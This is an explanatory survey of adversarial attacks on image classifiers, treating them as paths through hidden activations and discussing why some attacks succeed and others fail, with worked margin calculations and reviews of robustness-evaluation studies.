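# Adversarial attacks as paths through a network's hidden activations, and how successful and failed attacks differ

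## What a path through activation space is, and when an attack counts as successful

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually very small change to a neural network's input, made to get a wrong output. For example, a change too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have since studied it in malware detectors and speech recognition. The counterpart in language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

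A network computes its output in stages, called layers, and a change to the input alters the numbers each layer produces. Researchers can record those numbers and follow an attack as a path from the region where inputs of the right class usually lie toward the region of a wrong one. *Coloring the Black Box* (Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) defines a successful attack as a trajectory from the correct category to the wrong one, and a failed attack as the opposite. To use that definition, one has to know which space the path runs through, what moves along it, and how to tell when it has reached the wrong category.

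### Layers and activations

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a chain of functions, each taking the result of the one before. In the simplest case a layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned offset b and applies a fixed non-linear function φ:

h_l = φ(W_l · h_(l−1) + b_l), starting from the input, h_0 = x.

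φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The chain outputs one score per class, and these scores are called the logits Z_1, Z_2 and so on. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

Each number in a hidden vector h_l is an activation, the output of one hidden unit for the given input. A layer's activation space is the space whose points are the possible vectors h_l, and researchers also use the term for the space formed by joining several layers' vectors end to end. These spaces have many dimensions. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (Steinberg and Munro, 2022) examined an 18-layer network in which the input image has 3,072 numbers, the early layers have 65,536, and the layer just before the final scores has 512.

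Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How the attacks work

The perturbation is the change δ that the attacker adds, so the attacked input is x′ = x + δ. A budget ε limits its size, which can be measured in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L0 is the number of altered pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

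Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the network's output fits the true label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. If the loss were a straight-line function of the input, the worst perturbation within an L∞ budget would move every value by the full ε in its own bad direction:

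x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

If a unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the weighted sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. For a unit that reads a whole CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, it is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against that explanation. FGSM can still be used to generate attacks whether or not the explanation is right.

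The iterative attacks take many small steps of size α and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call theirs the basic iterative method (BIM):

x_(t+1) = Clip{ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_t, y)) }, with x_0 = x,

where Clip pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, replaces Clip by a projection onto whatever set of perturbations the attacker may use. For an L∞ budget the projection and the clipping coincide. What Mądry and colleagues add in practice is the starting point, which they draw at random from within the budget, many times over for the same image.

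All of these attacks are untargeted. They raise the loss on the true label, and any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t, replaces y with t, and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, to lower the loss on t. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network rated least likely, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

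Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term keeps δ small. The second falls to zero or below once the target class t has caught up with every other class, and a binary search finds the smallest weight c at which the attack succeeds. The number κ sets how large a lead the target should have. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero, so the objective gives no reward for going further once the attack crosses the border. In the untargeted version, f falls as any wrong class overtakes the true one. PGD, by contrast, keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out, even after it crosses the border. Two successful attacks on the same image may therefore end at very different depths inside the wrong region because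 one method stops earlier by design. A comparison of end points has to account for this difference.

### Three different things called a trajectory

Let h_l(x_t) be the activations at layer l after t steps of the attack. We can follow these activations across layers at a fixed step, or across steps at a fixed layer.

One kind of path runs across layers. It is the sequence of activation vectors that a single, unchanging input produces from the first layer to the last. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, treat depth as time. They work mainly with residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to what it receives, h_(l+1) = h_l + r_l(h_l), so an input moves through activation space one correction at a time. Inputs of the same class follow similar routes. An attacked image starts close to clean images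 of its own class, so they argue that for the attack to succeed, the correction at some layer must differ from theirs and move the image onto another class's route. They call this argument heuristic, and it is, since it implies that such a layer exists without identifying which one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, call the same kind of object a "layer-wise feature path".

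The second is a path across attack steps. Pardo and colleagues repeatedly recorded the activations of the same hidden layers while an iterative attack altered the image, and plotted them as a line.

Language models add a third kind of path, which runs across generated tokens. They write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. The hidden state at a given layer moves as the answer grows, and its successive positions form the path. The attacker need not change anything during this process, because the prompt may have been complete before the answer began. Pardo and colleagues only touched on something similar when they suggested, in closing, that one could map typical and atypical trajectories in recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item.

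A result about one kind of path does not carry over to another without an argument, partly because the spaces differ. A path across attack steps stays in one space, so the distance between consecutive points is well defined. A path across layers may go from a vector of 65,536 numbers to one of 8,192 and then 512, and distance is not defined between vectors of different dimensions. Researchers therefore compare the attacked input with the original at the same layer or, as Karkar and colleagues do, measure moves only between layers of equal size.

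A path across layers depends on the trained weights and one input, while a path across attack steps also depends on the attacker's step size and starting point. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points around a single image, the runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points would be, in nearly perpendicular directions, but with similar losses. They measured this in the input, not in the hidden layers, but it is still a reason not to treat one run's path as the only way to reach a wrong class. Finding that attacked and clean images diverge in the late layers also doesn't show at which attack step the label changes.

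### Success, failure and margin

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network's label after the attack is wrong, and a targeted attack succeeds if the label is the class the attacker chose. An attack fails if it doesn't produce the intended output within its budget and step limit. If an attack meant to make the network label a cat as a ship makes it label the cat as a dog instead, it fails as a targeted attack but would succeed as an untargeted one.

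The literature is less strict about this. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods generate adversarial, though they warn that "sometimes the attacker wins, and sometimes the machine learning model wins". Karkar and colleagues count an input as adversarial only if the label changes. The definition determines whether a dataset of adversarial inputs includes failed attacks. Sun and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and their ordinarily trained 18-layer network still labelled 4.9% of the results correctly, so about 490 of the inputs they class as adversarial are failed attacks. Steinberg and Munro attacked only the 9,267 test images that their network had already classified correctly, so that existing errors would not count as successful attacks. They then discarded the failed attacks, so their measurements cannot show how failures differ from successes.

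Whether an attack fails also depends on the method. At the same budget of 3/255, Steinberg and Munro's FGSM attack, which takes one step, succeeded on 7,710 of the 9,267 images, while BIM, with ten steps, succeeded on 9,240. BIM therefore succeeded on at least 1,530 images where FGSM had failed. It would be wrong to call those images robust because FGSM failed on them, since a perturbation within the budget does fool the network.

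Success and failure are all-or-nothing, and a graded quantity is often more useful. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x) = Z_y(x) − max_(i≠y) Z_i(x).

The label is right when the margin is above zero and wrong when it is below. An attack that lowers the margin from 5 to 0.2 doesn't change the label, so we need the margin to see how close the attack came to succeeding.

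The displacement is the difference between the activations of the attacked input and those of the original at the same layer. A large displacement does not guarantee a successful attack, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two classes and two units in its last hidden layer, with activations h = (2, 1) for some image. The first activation is the score of the correct class, and the second is the score of the other. The margin is (1, −1)·h = 2 − 1 = 1, so the network labels the image correctly.

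Displacing h by a length of 1 along (−0.71, 0.71) gives about (1.29, 1.71). The margin falls to about −0.41, so the output flips. A displacement of the same length along (0.71, 0.71) gives about (2.71, 1.71). Both scores rise by the same amount, so the margin is still 1 and the output doesn't change.

Whether a displacement flips the output depends on how far it moves h toward the border between the classes. Here the border lies 0.71 away from h, so a displacement must be at least that long to flip the output, and one of length 1 does so only if it points within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction. A quarter of all directions in a plane are that close, but almost none are in a layer of 512 units, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one (the typical cosine between the two is about 0.04). A randomly aimed displacement would have to be over twenty times as long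 as a well-aimed one to change the margin by the same amount. Something similar holds at the input, where Kurakin and colleagues note that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger.

The calculation is exact only for the last hidden layer, where each score is a weighted sum of the activations. In earlier layers, the damaging direction changes from one input to the next, and the layers that follow can stretch, shrink or rotate a displacement.

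### Reading a position in the space

A layer's activations can be thousands of numbers, so researchers often use a linear probe to tell which class they resemble. A linear probe is a simple linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. For layer k it computes softmax(W·h_k + b), with its own weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the paper's probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual set-up for language models, with one probe after each layer. A probe's accuracy measures how well a flat boundary separates the classes at that layer, but not whether later layers use that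 separation. A probe with too many inputs can also memorise its training set, so Alain and Bengio reduced the number of activations in large layers before fitting one.

The other instrument is the class centre, the average activation vector of a class at a given layer. Sun and colleagues average the activations of the class's training images, scale the result to length 1, and measure the cosine of the angle between it and a new input's activation vector. The centres of one class at successive layers form a reference path that can be compared with the path of a single image. This needs no further training, but it assumes that the class gathers around its average. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives reason to doubt this assumption in the early layers. In a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, he found that images formed a single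 undivided cloud at layer 34, split into animals and objects at layer 97, and formed clusters for individual classes only around layer 140. Distance from a class centre at layer 34 of such a network is therefore weak evidence about an image's class.

Pardo and colleagues mapped activations by training an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a vector into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them, and plotting those numbers. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, this reduced 1,536 activations to two numbers. Such a map can mislead. If we project the two-dimensional space from the example above onto the single axis (0.71, 0.71), the image starts at 2.12. The displacement that flips the output leaves it at 2.12, while the harmless one moves it to 3.12, so the successful attack appears not to have moved the image at all. An autoencoder is better than this projection at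 selecting what to keep, but it also bends the space, so equal lengths on the map may not be equal lengths in the layer.

Two-dimensional maps can still be useful, because real images occupy only a small part of the space available to them and a good reduction may lose little about them. But many researchers, including Karkar and colleagues, hold that attacked images tend to lie outside the region that clean data fill. A map fitted to clean activations has no data from there, so it may misrepresent them. Even with unaltered images, Pardo and colleagues saw some misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures land well inside the cluster of the wrong class, where they looked like legitimate members. The plot alone can't show whether their activations were typical of that class or whether reducing them to two numbers hid the difference. Answering that requires the full vectors, which Doimo uses throughout,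 working from distances between neighbouring points and drawing no conclusions from two-dimensional plots.

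## Following one attack step by step, and why some attempts fail

In 2019, Pardo and colleagues drew attacks on an image classifier as lines on a two-dimensional map of its hidden activations. Some lines reached the region of the class the attacker had chosen, and others stopped short. The maps cover only six images, but for any attack we can ask why one method, used on one image, succeeds for some target classes and fails for others. Part of the answer, according to later research on how attacks search for a perturbation, is that many attacks fail because of how the attacker ran them, even though a perturbation that works exists.

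### How the map works

The classifier was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. Its last three hidden layers had 512 units each and were dense, meaning that each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Pardo and colleagues joined the activations of these three layers into one vector, so each point on the map represents all three.

The autoencoder that drew the map was variational, meaning it also learned to spread the compressed points in a chosen pattern, here a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on zero. Once trained, it is a fixed function, so it can place new activations on the existing map. Many other plotting methods have to recompute the whole map when new points arrive, which makes them awkward for following an attack while it runs.

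A further network, the error estimator, reads the two map coordinates and predicts how wrong the classifier tends to be at that point. The error is

e = ½‖y − ŷ‖²,

where ŷ holds the classifier's ten outputs, each between 0 and 1, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A confident correct answer gives an error near 0, and a confident wrong one gives an error near 1. The estimator predicts the logarithm of e, because the errors span several orders of magnitude.

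Unaltered images of each class formed a cluster, and many of the images that the classifier got wrong lay between clusters. For example, a handwritten 4 that the MNIST network classified as a 2 lay between the clusters for 4 and 2. The predicted error was on average roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where some misclassified images had low predicted errors because they were inside the wrong cluster.

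Random noise can also move activations on the map, without any attack. Pardo and colleagues added random noise to 200 copies of a handwritten 1, and even weak noise pushed the activations of some copies toward the clusters for 2 and 4. When they trained an identical network on noisy digits, its activations moved much less. A long line on the map therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an attack, and how far a given change to the input moves the activations depends on how the network was trained.

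### Six images under attack

For the attacks, Pardo and colleagues took six CIFAR-10 test images and tried to push each one toward every class in turn. They set y_target to the vector with a 1 for the chosen class and repeated a gradient-sign step 100 times:

x_(t+1) = x_t − 0.01 · sign(∇ₓ E(x_t)), with E = ½‖y_target − ŷ‖².

They call this FGSM, although the repetition makes it closer to the basic iterative method.

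The lines differed from image to image, but several attacks often followed the same stretch of the map. Pardo and colleagues suggest that some activation patterns act as a "gateway" to others. The lines also crossed regions where the estimator predicted large errors, and the researchers propose that a defender could detect attacks there. Some attacks did not succeed within 100 steps. The attack easily made the network classify a white car as a ship, plane or truck, but could not make it classify the car as a bird, deer, dog or horse. The researchers do not mention the two remaining classes, cat and frog.

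The white car is only one example, so it can't establish that a network keeps vehicles and animals so far apart that an attack can move an image from one vehicle class to another but not to an animal class, though this may be true. Six images with nine wrong classes each give at most 54 attempts, and Pardo and colleagues report no success rate for them. They also don't measure how often two lines share a route, or specify how close two lines must be to count as sharing one. The classifier was weak, labelling only 76.2% of test images correctly before any attack.

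The map also covers only the three dense layers and leaves out the convolutional layers before them, which make up most of the network. It therefore can't show where the change began to grow. Finding that point requires comparing attacked and original images layer by layer.

Crossing a high-error region is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. A path that moves in small steps from one cluster to another has to pass through the area between them. On this map, the classifier makes many of its mistakes on ordinary images in that area, so the estimator predicts large errors there. A slow fade from a photograph of a car to a photograph of a ship would probably cross the same area, even though it isn't an attack. A defender also usually receives only the finished image, and if the attack ends well inside the wrong cluster, the estimator will predict a small error for that image. Detectors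 built on paths therefore need other evidence besides these crossings.

The perturbations may also be too large. Pardo and colleagues state no overall budget, and 100 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the full range from black to white and about 32 times the common budget of 8/255, which only the first three steps are certain to stay within. They don't give the pixel scale for CIFAR-10, and on a scale from −1 to 1 the same steps would cover half the range. On either scale, a line that reaches the target after 80 steps may belong to an image that has visibly changed, so the new label may no longer be clearly wrong.

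### How many steps an attack needs

The margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, gives a rough estimate of how long an attack should take. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small change δ,

margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) + g · δ.

By the same reasoning as in FGSM, the most damaging step of size α is δ = −α · sign(g). Pixel value i then lowers the margin by α|g_i|, and all of them together give

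margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) − α‖g‖₁.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the margin reaches zero after

T = margin(x) / (α‖g‖₁)

steps. The total change to each pixel value must be at least margin(x) / ‖g‖₁, however the attacker divides it into steps. For a margin of 3 and a step size of 0.01, this gives:

| L1 norm of the gradient | Fall in margin per step | Steps needed | Change needed per pixel value |
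|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 150 | 1.5 |

The attack needs 6 steps with a norm of 50 and 150 steps with a norm of 2, so at the smaller norm a run of 100 steps fails with the margin still at 1. All three images start with the same margin, so we can't predict from the margin alone which attacks will fail.

An attack can fail because its budget is too small as well as because it has too few steps. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by about 0.031. That is enough when the norm is 200. When the norm is 50, it is not enough, and extra steps would not help. When the norm is 2, the required change of 1.5 is larger than the entire pixel range of 0 to 1, so the estimate predicts failure for any number of steps.

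A targeted attack must eliminate the highest-scoring class's lead over the target. Suppose the white car's score leads the truck score by 3 and the deer score by 12, and the gradient of each lead has an L1 norm of 10. The attack then needs 30 steps to reach truck and 120 to reach deer, so a 100-step run reaches only truck. These numbers are invented because Pardo and colleagues report neither the scores nor the gradients, but the example shows that a step limit alone could produce the pattern they saw.

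The estimate's weak point is that it assumes a constant gradient. If the gradient's norm starts at 2 but grows by 2% with every step, the margin reaches zero after about 70 steps instead of 150, and the 100-step attack succeeds. The gradient's direction can also change, and then later steps may undo earlier ones.

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, derive a bound that allows for this. They work with Euclidean length instead of the largest pixel change. If L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change per unit of distance within the budget, and R is the straight-line distance from the original image to the attacked one, then

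margin(x_t) ≥ margin(x_0) − L · R.

R depends on how well the steps line up. A hundred steps of length 0.01 in a single direction give R = 1. If every step is perpendicular to all the others, R is only 0.1, and if each step reverses the one before, the attack ends where it started. With a starting margin of 3 and L = 10, the bound rules out success for the perpendicular steps, because they can lower the margin by at most 1. The bound allows the aligned steps to succeed but doesn't guarantee it, because they might move far in a direction that hardly affects the margin. The bound applies only to the path the attack took, so a different path that ends farther away may still succeed.

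### Resistant images and badly run attacks

An image resists at a given budget if no perturbation within that budget produces the wrong output. One failed attack doesn't prove this, since some images survived FGSM but not BIM. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every possible perturbation generally takes too much computation. The share of images that survive an attack, called robust accuracy, is therefore only an upper limit on the share that resist.

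*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways an attack can fail even though a suitable perturbation may exist, and proposes a test for each.

| What goes wrong | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace that part's derivative with a simple approximation |
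| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random variations |
| The program returns the last image instead of the best one | An earlier step had already fooled the model | Keep the best image found |
| The attack stops too early or takes unsuitable steps | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
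| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified copy but not the full model | Attack the full model |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries made the mistake of returning the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. This mistake is easy to miss in a record of a path, because an attack that crosses into the wrong region and drifts back out looks like a failure at its end point.

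A network can mask its gradients, hiding the direction in which an attacker should move, without becoming any harder to fool. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network to produce final probabilities so extreme that the computed gradient becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a sign-based attack never changes the original image. In a test by Pintor and colleagues, the original attack left 95% of 100 MNIST images correctly classified. When they computed the gradient from the scores before the softmax, that fell to 1%.

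Zou and colleagues observed a less extreme case in a six-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the network for picking the right label and made it pick at random half the time. Under PGD, this network had 56% accuracy, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training. During the attack, its gradients were about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's. Successive gradients had a cosine of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary network, so consecutive steps tended to partly undo each other.

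The attack had many more steps than it needed to reach its budget of 7, since it took 250 steps of length 0.3, which add up to 75. The budget was also large. If the attacker spread it evenly, every pixel value could change by about 32/255.

However, most of the surviving images were still vulnerable to other attacks. Zou and colleagues tested the network trained by reinforcement learning on attacked images made using the ordinary network, and its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and uses no gradients, left the two networks with almost the same accuracy, 11.96% and 11.6%. So did AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD, with 16.71% and 15.42%. The new training had made PGD's search harder, but other methods could still reach the regions that produce wrong answers almost as easily.

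Some attacks fail because their steps are too small. Pintor and colleagues re-ran an evaluation of a defence that combines several networks. The original attack took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, just short of the 0.031 allowed. It left 48% of the images correctly classified, which fell to zero with 100 steps. In another evaluation, the attack multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign, so small gradients produced tiny steps. Using the sign and 100 iterations reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

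Steps of a fixed size can also keep an attack from settling. Suppose the best value for a pixel is 0.5 and its current value is 0.495. A step of 0.01 takes it to 0.505, and the next one takes it back to 0.495. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out more generally that PGD's use of the gradient's sign can prevent convergence even on a convex objective, which has no false optimum to get stuck in.

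Doldo and colleagues found that many failed PGD runs end in such loops. With a fixed step size, each PGD update depends only on the current image, so once the attack returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence forever. This often happens at the edge of the budget. The gradient points toward a target outside the budget, the projection pulls the image back, and the attack alternates between two points. One CIFAR-10 run entered a two-point loop after 845 steps, and another entered a four-point loop after 934.

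Successful runs were far shorter than failed ones. The median successful attack took three steps in eleven of the twelve defended models and two in the other. Each step was a quarter of the budget and the attack began at the original image, so three steps could not reach the edge of the budget. In eight of the models, the median failed run started to repeat itself in fewer than 100 steps. In two others, at least half of the failed runs reached the 1,000-step limit without a detected loop.

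A run that enters a loop will never succeed, but another attack on the same image might. Doldo and colleagues tested this on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models by restarting from a new random point whenever a run looped. The restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, so an unlucky starting point explains few of those failures. The choice of method sometimes mattered more. On CIFAR-100, PGD's results differed by up to seven points from those of a stronger set of attacks.

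An attack can fail when it follows the gradient of a loss that doesn't match the attacker's goal of changing the label. Pintor and colleagues give the example of a defence that adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. The original attack sometimes got stuck in that class. Taking more steps and avoiding the reject class lowered robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

The loss may also have contributed to what happened to the white car. In the classifier that Pardo and colleagues attacked, each output ŷ_k is a separate squashed version of its score Z_k, and the squared error gives the gradient

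∂E/∂Z_k = (ŷ_k − y_k) · ŷ_k · (1 − ŷ_k),

where y is the target vector. Suppose the car output is 0.99 and the bird output is 0.0001. The gradient is then about 0.0098 for the car score and −0.0001 for the bird score. If the two scores are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the attack puts nearly 100 times as much weight on lowering "car" as on raising "bird". For a truck output of 0.01, by contrast, the two weights are equal.

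Such an attack would favour classes to which the network already assigns a small probability. Attacks toward several unlikely classes would also start in nearly the same direction, since they all begin by lowering the car score. That would explain some of the shared routes on the map even if the network has no gateway. Pardo and colleagues did not publish the outputs, so this remains a possible explanation. Repeating the attack with a loss based on the scores, such as Carlini and Wagner's, would test it.

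The lack of a budget is a stronger reason not to call the car resistant. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 100 steps of 0.01 are enough to turn the car into any other image, including a photograph that the network correctly labels as a bird. So a perturbation that works exists within those 100 steps, and the attack failed to find it. Pintor and colleagues use this reasoning in their last test, where they remove the budget and treat any remaining failure as a fault in the search.

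*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to machine-read ballots, uses the same check. A budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the whole image, so robust accuracy should be zero. But an iterative attack with momentum that used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, left one version of a 20-layer network with 16% robust accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign of masked gradients.

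Pintor and colleagues also applied this test to six published models with high reported robust accuracy. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the search can miss perturbations that exist, but not that one exists within 8/255, the limit used for the reported robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy could therefore be lower than reported or about the same.

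Some attacks still fail after careful checking. None of the six tests gave a warning for a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images with their correct labels. Its robust accuracy was 48%, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Pintor and colleagues caution that the absence of warnings doesn't rule out a stronger attack. Still, a failure that remains after the known faults are fixed is much better evidence of resistance than the first failed run.

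### Recording PGD at every step

A record of the whole run might help to tell apart failed attacks that have different causes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded PGD runs on three copies of a small convolutional network that classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. One copy was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

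For each network, Durgule followed 3,000 images that it had classified correctly before the attack. Each attack began at a random point and took 20 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. At every step he recorded the loss, the cosine between successive gradients and whether the network still classified the image correctly. He measured robust accuracy separately, with three random starts per image, and counted an image as robust only if all three attacks failed.

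| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose quickly in the ordinary network and slowly in the other two, which had similar curves and average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Yet the robust accuracy of those two networks differed by almost 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2. Durgule concludes that the shape of an attack's path describes the search and does not measure robustness.

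But Durgule recorded those loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, 72.98% and 75.26%. We would expect similar curves there if loss does track robustness, so the main comparison does not support the claim. A fair test would compare the curves at 0.2, where the networks' robust accuracy differs. Durgule recorded runs at that budget too but presents only the results for 0.1.

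The gradient directions support it better. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2. The two networks had very different paths despite nearly equal robust accuracy at that budget, so a network can be robust without steadily aligned gradients. Erratic gradients don't guarantee robustness either, since Zou and colleagues' network had them and still failed against other attacks. Low alignment is therefore a reason to try another attack before calling an image resistant. Durgule used only PGD, so his 68.24% is also an upper limit.

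He considers the step at which the label first changes to be the clearest sign of robustness. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step. Failures in the network trained at 0.1 were spread over the run, while many images in the one trained at 0.2 survived to the end. This measure partly repeats robust accuracy, which counts the images that never fail. The difference between the two adversarially trained networks should be modest at this budget. Dividing robust accuracy by accuracy without attack suggests that about 85% of correctly classified images survive in one and 89% in the other. The timing adds details about the images that do fail, such as whether they failed immediately or only near the end.

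The "geometry" in Durgule's title refers to the geometry of the loss and its gradients at the input. He recorded no hidden activations, so his results don't show whether paths through the hidden layers differ between successful and failed attacks.

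## How far an attack moves the representation at each layer

Most studies since 2017 have found that an attack moves a network's activations only a little in the early layers and much more in the late ones. But nearly all of them measured only successful attacks, so their results can't show whether failed attacks differ.

### A distance that works at every layer

Steinberg and Munro divide the length of the displacement at layer l by a constant for that layer:

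D_l = ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ / N_l.

N_l is the average distance between the activations of two different unaltered images at layer l, taken over all 42,934,011 pairs among 9,267 images. When the distance an attack moves an image at that layer is divided by N_l, a value of 1 means that the attack moved the image as far as two different images are apart on average.

Without dividing by N_l, distances from different layers are hard to compare. A layer with 65,536 activations tends to give larger distances than one with 512 because it adds up more differences. The scale of a layer is also partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and offsets and halving the weights applied to its activations leaves the network's output the same for every input. This doubles both the raw displacement at that layer and N_l, so D_l doesn't change.

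Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*, divide by the length of the original activation vector instead. This also removes the arbitrary scale, but the result can be small even when an attack moves one image's activations all the way to another's. For example, if two images have the activations (10, 1) and (10, 2) and an attack moves the first exactly onto the second, their measure gives about 0.1, while dividing by the distance between the two images gives 1. ReLU activations are never negative, so images often share a large common part like the 10 here. A relative change of 0.1 in one study may therefore be a bigger shift, compared with the distance between images, than 0.3 in another.

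### Ten checkpoints in one network

Steinberg and Munro applied this measure to their 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, recording activations at ten checkpoints. Checkpoint 1 is the image itself, checkpoints 2 to 6 lie among the convolutional layers, and checkpoint 7 is the last hidden layer. The last three are the class scores, the probabilities, and the final label (written as a 1 and nine zeros), and each contains ten numbers.

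Besides FGSM and BIM with their budget of 3/255, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for up to 1,000 iterations.

| Attack | Success rate | Failed attacks left out | Growth of the displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.20% | 1,557 | Jumps between scores and probabilities |
| BIM | 99.71% | 27 | Smoothest from input to output |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0 | Smallest in the hidden layers, jumps between probabilities and label |

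For all three attacks, the average normalised distance mostly rose with depth. Some of this rise comes from the measurement itself. At the input, a perturbation of 3/255 has a length of at most 0.65, while two random CIFAR-10 images are nearly 20 apart, so the distance for FGSM and BIM starts at about 0.03. At checkpoint 10, the distance must be about 1.11 for every successful attack, because any two different labels are equally far apart and about a tenth of the image pairs used to compute N_l share a label. A failed attack would have a distance of exactly zero there, because the label doesn't change. The hidden layers are more informative, because selecting only successful attacks doesn't determine the distance there.

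The average distance fell between checkpoints 7 and 8, the one exception to the rise. Steinberg and Munro note that only a linear step separates these two checkpoints, whereas most of the earlier ones follow a convolution and a ReLU. The dip means that the final weights stretched the attack's displacement less than ordinary differences between images. A likely reason is that the ten scores depend on at most ten of the 512 directions in the last hidden layer, and training tuned those directions to separate the classes. Any part of the displacement outside them has no effect on the scores. If this is right, much of the movement at checkpoint 7 was irrelevant to the label.

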